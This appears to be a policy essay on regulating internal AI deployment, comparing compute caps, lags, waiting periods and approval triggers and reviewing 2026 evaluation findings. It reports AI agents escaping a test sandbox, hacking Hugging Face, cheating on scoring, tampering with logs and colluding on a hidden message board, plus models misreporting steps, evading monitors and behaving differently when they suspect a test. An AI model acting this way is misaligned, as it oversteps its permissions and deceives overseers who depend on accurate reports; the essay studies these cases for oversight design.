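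### Choosing between a cap and a lag

Supporters of fixed rules disagree about which to try first. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather block internal deployment than move computing power away from research. Lifland and Romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think caps on research computing power are about as good or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. They use "lag" for a rule that makes companies do AI research with models of a certain age, and "freeze" for one that bars any model above a set capability level. The table compares a cap with a lag.

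| | Compute cap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The amount of AI research | The models that may help with it |
| When it slows progress most | At once, while models are less capable | Later, when each new model would speed up research a great deal |
| What an auditor has to classify | Every job on the company's chips | Every task that staff give to a model that is still too new |
| How a company might cheat | Use outside chips or call capabilities research safety work | Run the new model on chips that nobody monitors |

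A cap alone would still let a company's newest and least understood model run all the research that the cap allowed, while a lag alone would let the company use every chip it owned for research with older models. Politics aside, Lifland and Romeo would combine the two, to get the immediate slowdown of a cap and the long-term benefits of a lag. They think the two are close enough in value that if one turned out to be much more feasible, supporters should push for that one.

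### What politicians might accept

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast its capabilities advance. The letter did not settle how to do this. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring.

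Leicht divides the options into three kinds. Input limits, such as compute caps, reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period.

Input limits are the easiest to win political support for, because they are simple to measure and agree on. They can also appeal to people who are not worried about safety. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta, which he runs, might move computing power from research to serving customers, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, has similarly talked about putting more into products. But Leicht thinks that companies could game input limits fairly easily, and that most forms of pacing are close to unworkable today. In Leicht's view, a lasting system would have to combine all three, one after another.

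Leicht still expects the government to try, probably after more incidents or a burst of very fast progress. If no well-designed rule is ready by then, politicians may shut down a company or two, or ban new models. They might also order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which the AI Futures Project lists as a possible stopgap. Leicht argues that people who want AI to advance quickly therefore have a reason to support modest pacing now, since it could spare the industry a much harsher crackdown later. They could support it without accepting any particular safety standard, because a speed limit gives society time to react whatever the danger is.

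### Day 61

A fixed waiting period is the same length for safe and dangerous models. Under a 60-day wait, a company has to keep a harmless model out of its research for two months, but it can give a scheming model access to the training cluster on day 61. If nobody learns anything about the model during the wait, the wait only postpones the danger. Wang's version at least sets the time aside for testing, but it does not specify what result a model must achieve, so a model that failed every test could still start work when the wait ended, unless another rule prevented it.

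The tests may also take longer than the wait. METR's review of automated research at Anthropic came out nearly four months after the date it covered, which would have been too late for even a 90-day wait. Evaluators already working inside the company might be quicker, but 14 days leaves little time to test a model on tasks that last for days.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but more importantly, the company needs to stop using that model until it has a good remedy. Fixed limits also do little to reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design, such as one whose reasoning people can follow. In August, the AI Futures Project's ideal was therefore a limit on risk itself, such as a ceiling of 1% per month on the risk of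 an existential catastrophe like human extinction or the permanent loss of control to AI. But it warned that such a system would be hard to run well and easier for a government to abuse.

Supporters of a fixed waiting period can reply that it is most useful when nobody can reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones. If tests could do this, a company could use the safe models immediately and never use the dangerous ones, so a waiting period would add little. Until they can, an approver will sometimes let a dangerous model start work on the first day, whereas a waiting period delays every model, including that one.

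The waiting time is useful even without a conclusive test. Security staff can protect the weights better, and engineers can build better monitors. If the model is public, its users can report faults. If someone discovers on day 40 that the model deceives its monitors, the model will not yet have had a chance to shape its successor.

A government could also combine a waiting period with case-by-case approval. In Amodei's proposals, the waiting period sets a minimum, and a separate power to block internal deployment could apply to a model that does badly in its tests. The waiting period would itself involve some case-by-case judgement, because an agency that wanted to make it longer than 90 days would need to explain why 90 was not enough.

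## Whether the uses that need approval can be defined

Any approval gate needs a trigger, meaning a description of the uses that need approval before they begin. Waiting periods need one too, because someone has to decide which models must wait and which work counts as AI research. In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a simple trigger, under which no AI system could improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The word "improve" is also a problem because, read literally, it covers a model that tidies up a script for filtering training data.

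A workable definition lets staff tell before they start whether they need approval. It also has to cover the dangerous uses without producing so many routine requests that approvers stop reading them.

### Where coding help becomes autonomous research

Amodei's spectrum runs from routine help to models that build their successors without human intervention, but neither end works as a trigger for approval. Requiring approval for routine help would cover much of the daily work at a company where Claude writes most of the code. A rule limited to the far end would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one engineer involved and truthfully say that a human had intervened.

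One way to separate uses that need approval from those that don't is by the model's capability. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the company called it "plausible" that models with very good supporting software were not far from this threshold. But the same model can be used to fix a typo or to run a thousand experiments, so a threshold for models doesn't determine which uses need approval.

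It seems better to define these uses by which decisions the company has handed over to AI models. IFP, a Washington think tank, distinguishes two skills in AI research, software engineering, where models write the code for experiments, and research taste, where they decide which experiments are worth trying. A trigger based on this distinction would require the company to get approval before letting AI agents choose experiments and start them on the training cluster without a person agreeing to each one, or change the code or data behind a frontier model unsupervised.

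Agents that try out thousands of training recipes overnight would need approval, but an engineer who asks Claude for a data filter and checks it before using it would not. Anthropic's crashing training jobs are harder to classify, because Claude tested settings on live jobs to find the fault. Committee approval could delay a two-hour repair like this, so the requirement needs a minimum size, perhaps 10,000 chip-hours of experiments.

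A human who approves everything is harder to deal with. If agents propose 400 experiments in an eight-hour day and one engineer approves them all, each gets 72 seconds, which is too short to understand an experiment. A rule could limit how many approvals one person gives in a day, but someone would still have to judge whether that person had understood the experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks that "with some iteration" auditors could learn to recognise when a model is conducting or assisting AI research. That is plausible for the clear cases, which may be most of them.

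### Access to weights

A company could require approval whenever a person or program outside a list of registered systems tries to read, copy, move or modify model weights. The list is necessary because ordinary serving and training use the weights constantly. The rule would cover, for example, an engineer who opens the weights file, a script that copies it to another data centre, and a researcher who retrains the model outside a registered job to remove its refusals.

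Access to the weights is the easiest of the three uses to define. The weights are files in known places, and a computer can block access to them regardless of how capable the model is or why someone wants it. Nobody has to decide whether the access counts as research.

The rule has to cover anything made from the weights, because a compressed copy is a different file that may run almost as well. A thief could also take the file in small pieces, which is a reason to limit the total amount of data that leaves the network. If a model fills one terabyte and only one gigabyte an hour can leave, stealing all of it takes about six weeks. Distillation, which means training a new model on an old model's answers, needs a separate rule because it copies much of the old model's ability without access to its weights.

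### Large agent runs

A run has several features that a trigger could measure. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Measure | Example threshold | How a dangerous run could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000 at once | Fewer but faster agents do the same work |
| Duration | 24 hours | Thousands of agents finish in an afternoon |
| Computing power | 100,000 chip-hours | Better chips and software do more with the same hours |
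| Permissions | Any power to change training, security or monitoring systems | Agents obtain permissions that nobody gave them |
| Outside contact | Any connection beyond the company's network | Agents break out of a sealed environment |

Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they run gives agent-hours. OpenAI's mathematics run came to at most 880,000 agent-hours. Size is easy to check but is a fairly poor measure of danger, since one agent that can edit the monitoring software might do more damage than thousands proving theorems. Counting agents is also harder when their number changes during a run. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call on, so a run that starts with 100 agents may have 2,000 an hour later. The limit should therefore apply to the largest number of agents the run is able to start.

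Permissions and outside contact are closer to the danger, but an application can list only those the company plans to allow. In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sealed test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. If the application form had covered only planned internet access, reviewers would presumably have approved that test.

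It therefore makes sense to require approval when a run passes any one of the limits. For models that are good at hacking, the company could also treat every sealed environment as one that might leak, so that even an offline test of hacking ability would need approval. That would cover the July test but would also increase the number of applications.

### One large run split into small ones

A team that wants to run 5,000 agents could stay under a limit of 1,000 by starting ten runs of 500. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers used the same trick to avoid the report, making several smaller deposits instead. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up transactions for this purpose. Banks must also add up the cash they know one person has brought in on the same day.

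To add up agent runs, an auditor has to know which ones belong together. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log, for each research job, which agent started it and which jobs and agents it started in turn. An auditor could then trace thousands of agents back to a single instruction. But if ten researchers each start 500 agents by hand, and all the agents use the same results folder, the logs would show ten unrelated runs.

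Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay on controlling advanced AI, offer a broader way to count. They define a "compute causal graph" for any model output, which contains the computations whose results could have changed that output. This would group the ten runs together, because each one's results affected the others. But such a graph has no natural end, since it would also include the model's training and probably much of the research that came before it.

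In practice a rule would need a cut-off for which runs to count together, such as all runs within two weeks that use the same family of models and share results. A computer can check these conditions. A ban on deliberate splitting, like the one for bank deposits, would cover teams that arrange their work to fall just outside the conditions, but proving intent takes an investigation.

### Checkpoints and "significantly" better models

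A waiting period that starts "after training" makes sense only if nobody uses the model before then. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, the company deployed several snapshots of the model for provisional internal use during late-stage training, and their use broadened over time. Unless the rule also covers unfinished models, staff could use one throughout the last weeks of training and have to stop only when it was finished.

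Wang's filing rule avoids this because each checkpoint has its own waiting period, which starts the day the auditor receives its hash. Any such rule also has to define when use begins. A METR chart that Brinton reproduces dates Anthropic's internal snapshots from when most employees could use them. That date is reasonable for studying productivity but too late for an approval requirement, because 20 researchers with access to the training cluster could do a lot of harm before the rest of the staff got the model.

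Applying Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" requires a scale for measuring capability, a model to compare the new one with, and a margin that counts as significant. The same model might be a big step on one scale and an ordinary one on another. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

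The size of the margin matters just as much. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the index in METR's chart. If the rule compared internal models with public ones and set the margin at five points, Anthropic would have spent those seven months close to the threshold, and small changes in the tests could have decided whether a model had to wait.

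One of Lifland and Romeo's definitions of a deployment lag does not use a margin. It lets a company use any model that is no more capable than the ones it trained a given number of months ago. The company could then use a small, cheap model as soon as it finished training, but would have to wait to use any model that was a real advance. The company still needs a way to measure capability, and a single score can hide a large jump in one skill. A model might score two points higher overall but be far better at hacking, so the rule should probably require separate tests for a few dangerous skills.

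### Safety research and urgent security work

Most proposals exempt safety research, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. When it modelled a rule that reserved 25% of computing power for safety, it assumed this work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Dean and Larsen therefore count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they cannot give a precise definition, but think the exact line matters little as long as exempt work cannot produce large capability gains. As a check, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power they use.

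Such a broad definition causes more problems under some rules than others. A mixed project uses up part of a limited allowance under a compute cap and is delayed under a waiting period. Under case-by-case approval, the approver can allow it, so the definition can be broad if harmless safety projects get a quick answer.

Urgent security work needs different treatment. If intruders are inside the company's network and the security team wants its newest model to search the code for the vulnerability they used, making the team wait even a day would be unreasonable. Wang's emergency exception would allow the search if the auditor agreed. Anthropic's general exemption for security work is simpler but riskier, because the agents with some of the most sensitive permissions might get the least review.

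A narrower exemption could depend on an event that others can confirm, such as an actual intrusion. The team could start work immediately but could not touch the training systems, and it would need approval within 24 hours to continue.

### One request under each rule

Suppose a research team wants to use 5,000 agents for 72 hours to look for ways to make training more efficient, a total of 360,000 agent-hours, or about 41 years of continuous work. The agents would run on an unreleased checkpoint that finished training nine days ago, and the company filed its hash with an auditor the same day. Everyone agrees that the checkpoint is significantly more capable than the company's previous model.

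| Rule | Can the run start today? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Yes | Nothing beforehand |
| Company approval | Depends | The model's risk level and the agents' permissions |
| Outside approval | Depends | The same facts, and whether an earlier approval covers this run |
| 10-day filing rule | No, but it can tomorrow | Days since the company filed the hash |
| 14-day wait | No, but it can in five days | Days since training ended |
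| 60-day wait | No, but it can in 51 days | Days since training ended |
| 15% compute cap | Depends | How much of the allowance is left |

Under company approval, the answer would depend partly on which company's framework applied. If the model had reached the relevant capability level, Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 5,000 agents counted as a large-scale deployment. OpenAI would look mainly at whether the model was Critical, and Anthropic at whether this was a "relevant" deployment decision. A careful safety officer at any of the three would also ask whether the agents could reach the internet, start training runs by themselves or change the code that will train the next model.

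An outside approver would need the same facts. If it had already approved the model for internal use, it would also have to check whether that approval covered 5,000 agents or only a few researchers. If it could only block runs, the team could start without waiting for an answer.

Suppose the company has a million chips and measures its use over two weeks. That gives it 336 million chip-hours, of which a 15% compute cap allows about 50 million for capability research. If the 5,000 agents need 500 chips between them, and each keeps an experiment running on four more, the whole run uses 20,500 chips for 72 hours. That is about 1.5 million chip-hours, or 3% of the allowance, so the run can go ahead unless other teams have already used nearly all of the allowance. The experiments take 40 times as much computing power as the agents, so a trigger that counted only the agents' own chips would miss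 almost all of the run's computing power.

The three waiting rules block this checkpoint but not the project. The team could start the same 5,000 agents this afternoon on the previous model, which is the weakness that Gould and Bostock identified. It might also get a safety-research exemption from the 14-day wait by redescribing the work as a search for wasted computing power that might be a sign of sabotage. That would be harder under Wang's rule, which exempts only safety testing.

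### Thresholds that became outdated

Compute thresholds in AI law show how a clearly defined limit can become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's law uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds are popular because a company can estimate the computing power it will use before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, or roughly a third of the EU's threshold. It outperformed the original GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about twice the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in just over two years.

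Companies can also design products to stay below a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on processing power and on the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 whose slower connections put it below the limit. The government took about a year to rewrite the rule.

A limit of 1,000 agents could become outdated even faster, since next year's agents may each do several times as much. An agency would need the power to change the number without new legislation, ideally on a fixed schedule. Triggers based on access should last longer, because copying the weights or changing the monitoring software will be risky however fast the agents work.

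Access to weights is the most reliable trigger, followed by permission to change sensitive systems and planned contact with the outside world. Limits on the size of a run are usable if someone adds related runs together and keeps the numbers up to date. Filing dates are also clear, but deciding which models require a filing still depends on a measure of capability. There is no similarly mechanical test for whether work is AI research, whether a model is significantly better, or whether a mixed project is mainly about safety.

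IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about how far automation will go to reach a compromise. Someone who expects AI never to reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to it. This works only if both sides understand the threshold the same way, which is a reason to prefer measurable triggers, even crude ones. If a trigger is vague, the team that wants the run decides whether it has to apply for approval. A crude trigger will send some harmless runs to a reviewer, who can approve them quickly.

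## What a reviewer can find out before use begins

Before a use begins, most of the evidence a reviewer has about its safety comes from tests. During 2026, AI companies and outside investigators published a good deal about what tests had found in certain models and what went wrong later. These publications suggest that a short review catches obvious faults but misses many of the worst ones.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

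Until early 2026, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It added a 24-hour restriction for Claude Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much during training. During those 24 hours, only a small group of testers had access to the first usable version, and Anthropic kept it out of internal tools in which a model can act on its own, such as Claude Code. Anthropic describes the restriction in the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and faults.

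During that time, specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, and the team also tested a version with suppressed awareness of being tested. They checked for hidden abilities and skill at evading safeguards. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff to see how the new model would have responded.

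The review found no sign that the model had coherent goals in conflict with Anthropic's, and it recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders considered the recommendation and lifted the block. Staff got the model on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic (2026) published its full assessment of the model's alignment risks.

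Anthropic concedes that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and some earlier versions seemed to hide having done so. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* describes a case where someone asked the model to end one evaluation and it shut down every evaluation on the system, despite warnings to be careful. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic's staff therefore worked with a worse-behaved model than outside users later received.

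Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed problems. The auditor could not convincingly simulate very long tasks, and the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small number of tests. A small group of testers could not use the model in as many ways as the whole company would. Because the deadline was short, everyone tended to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. The company's August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, has a section on how it reviews models before deploying them internally.

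### Models that suspect a test

Tests are less informative if the model can recognise them. O’Brien’s *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperatively than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI’s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

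The 96% figure measures how often the model had the thought, not whether the thought changed its behavior. It is still a problem for a reviewer, because only 4% of runs show what the model does without that thought. A reviewer who wanted 1,000 such runs would need about 25,000 in total.

One Anthropic measure comes closer to behaviour by examining the model's internal states for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the measure found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says this awareness makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But cheema complains that the company gives almost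 no estimate of how much the behaviour changes, or whether it gets better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same addition reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the result comes from one task, so the exact numbers may not hold for other tasks.

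Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests and add a safety margin to cover the difference.

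A model that suspects it is being tested can also cause real harm. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

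Reviewers can partly get around the problem of test awareness by looking inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings so that they can suppress its awareness of a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to get this access. But it is hard to know whether the suppression worked completely. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its risk assessment is limited by the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

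### Replaying real conversations

A reviewer can start from real use instead of making tests look more realistic. OpenAI has developed a method for this called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on four models in the GPT-5 series.

1. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations that users had with an old model, with identifying details removed.
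2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. AI graders count how often each known kind occurs, and the company uses these rates as its forecast.
5. After release, the company applies the same graders to real conversations and checks the forecast.

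The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at results from real use. Across the models, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. Forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven, about as good as guessing. The new model also suspected it was being tested about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real use.

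The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. Most came within two to five times the real rate, but the largest error, for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was a factor of 21. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Much of the error came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently, which better engineering could reduce. Williams and colleagues also found that, over all 20 categories, the method was no better than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a reviewer most needs help.

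Deployment Simulation suits a chatbot better than a large internal project. The main study excluded conversations by OpenAI's own staff and those in its coding tool, Codex, and it simulated only one reply at a time. An agent's later steps depend on what its earlier steps did to files and networks, so a replay has to imitate those effects. The researchers report promising results from having a model simulate the tools, even for internal agents. But the method needs records of similar past use, and there are none for the first run of 10,000 agents.

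Evaluators can also match a test to its purpose by building a realistic version of the workplace. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given the role of research assistant at an AI company. An approver would want to know something close to this before letting a model do AI research. The paper also measured how well the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment, which affects how far an approver should rely on the results.

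### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure of an internal test happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that its public models have. Agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The prototype was the main driver of the attack.

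OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked on the company's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

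The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

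Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusion, according to Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, a week after the period METR studied had ended, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never intended to release it (OpenAI, 2026). A one-day review might have caught part of the problem. The agents learned to cheat within hours, so a short rehearsal of the same test would probably have revealed the cheating. But a reviewer who tested one copy at a time could not have seen hundreds of agents working together, and a 24-hour review would have been too short to show the whole attack, which lasted six days.

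An approver who asked about earlier incidents would have had a better chance, because there had been warning signs for weeks. Those signs could have justified a smaller run, or a delay until the company had strengthened the test environment, though an approver at OpenAI might not have insisted on either.

The approver could also have examined the environment instead of the model, by asking before the run which networks and passwords an escaped agent might reach and who would be watching. A reviewer cannot find every weakness that a skilled hacking model might, but live monitoring by someone with the power to stop the run could have ended it in hours instead of days.

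Checking the test environment would have helped even more in Anthropic's own incidents. In the four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, the company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner. Someone could have found the mistake without a theory of the model's goals, by trying to open a website from inside the test.

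All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, the kind of test an approver would want to see before allowing wider use. To measure what a model can do, testers often have to remove its safeguards and give it realistic targets. An approval requirement that applies only after testing would therefore miss some of the most dangerous internal uses.

### Faults that appear in days and faults that need scale

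The table sorts the faults found in 2026 by what it would take for a reviewer to see them.

| Fault | Evidence | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights on request | Mythos Preview refused | Hours of targeted tests |
| Inventing completed steps | The 24-hour review found it | Hours or days of ordinary tests |
| Cheating on a difficult task | OpenAI's agents found a method within four hours | A short rehearsal of the real task |
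| Trying to get round restrictions | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Mythos Preview's monitored responses | Tens of thousands of realistic responses |
| Clear dishonesty about its actions | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, from earlier versions of Mythos Preview | Millions of realistic responses |
| Many agents breaking rules together | About 1,200 OpenAI agents over a week | Large runs that last for days |

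If a fault appears once in 10,000 responses, a reviewer needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears once in 500,000, the reviewer needs about 1.5 million. A large AI company could produce that many in a day, so the main difficulty is making them realistic. Adding computers also does not shorten the wait for a fault that appears only on the third day of a task.

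How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the setting. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of UK AISI's runs, where it had a hacking task and a live internet connection. A reviewer who had sampled only office work could have found almost no misbehavior and wrongly concluded that it would be just as rare in hacking tasks. This is another reason to approve a model for particular uses, with evidence from each.

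A one-day review is therefore a reasonable way to stop an obviously dangerous model and set conditions for its first use, but passing it is weak evidence that thousands of agents can safely work for a month. Even with much more data, somebody has to decide what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic assesses risk by collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are usually good. The argument over safety cases is largely about whether approvers can currently do better than that.

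### Widening access in stages

Staged access lets a company collect evidence that a short review cannot provide. The company might start with 20 researchers, each running one agent at a time on a closed network for a week. If the logs showed no problems, the approver could allow 100 agents at once, then 1,000, and only later let them start jobs on the training cluster. Anthropic's testers had to choose between keeping Mythos Preview away from most staff and seeing it used in many different ways. With staged access, they could keep it from most staff at first and then gradually see more kinds of use.

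The more a company increases the number of agents at each stage, the more incidents the next stage could bring. Suppose 100 agents work for a week without a serious incident. The true average is then unlikely to be above about three incidents per 100 agents per week, because at that average a week without any would happen only about 5% of the time. At that same average, a next stage of 200 agents would have six incidents a week, and one of 1,000 agents would have 30. Going from 10 agents to 10,000 takes three steps if the company multiplies the number by ten each time, or about ten steps if it doubles it. At a week per stage, doubling takes about seven weeks longer.

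This calculation assumes that the agents act independently and that their work stays the same. At OpenAI they did not act independently, and groups of agents may start to cooperate only above a certain size. So no series of small runs without incident can prove that a large one is safe. The company must still be able to stop the large run at the first serious sign of trouble.

A stage also produces useful evidence only if somebody notices what happens in it. OpenAI did not discover the link between its agents and the Hugging Face attack until a week after the period METR studied. A company that moved to a new stage and enlarged its run every two days would have done so about three times in that week alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than UK AISI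 had expected. Later stages, which have more agents, may therefore also need better monitors than early ones.

UK AISI used a version of staged access on its own work. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after finishing a first phase of security work. The pause lasted roughly two months, much longer than Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview.

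### Approvals that expire

Some evidence emerges long after a reasonable review period would have ended. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and found three. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An approver checking that model's record during those seven months would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

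An approval should therefore last for a limited time, and important new evidence should reopen it early, even if the evidence concerns an older model. Companies already revise their conclusions in this way. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic's earlier risk assessment for Mythos Preview included a section on observations that could change its conclusions. An approver could specify that approval lapses if one of those observations occurs.

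Renewal also lets the approver check the applicant's predictions. As in Deployment Simulation, the company could record beforehand how often it expects agents to evade restrictions or misreport their work, then compare these forecasts with the logs when it applies again. A company whose last three forecasts were 20 times too low should get approval only for a smaller run next time, whatever its latest tests show.

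## Whether approvers refuse, and how approval becomes routine

A reviewer who finds a serious fault still has to be willing to refuse the request. Nobody has a long record of approvals for internal AI use yet. But governments and companies have run approval systems for other risky activities for decades, and auditors have documented in detail how several of those systems failed.

### The surveillance court

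The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the closest existing equivalent to a court-like panel for AI. It decides whether the US government may tap phones or search property to gather intelligence on foreign powers and their agents. Its hearings are secret, and only the government attends. By 2013 the court had refused about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

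Those figures left out much of what the judges do. The government has to send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the judge questions the draft, the government can rewrite or withdraw the application, and neither is counted as a refusal. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

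Since 2015 the law has required the courts to publish their own count every year, including modified orders and refusals, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports both the count of final applications and the courts' own count for 2025. Of the final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight, or about 3%. The courts' own count covers drafts instead of final applications and includes physical searches. The courts received 257, granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.

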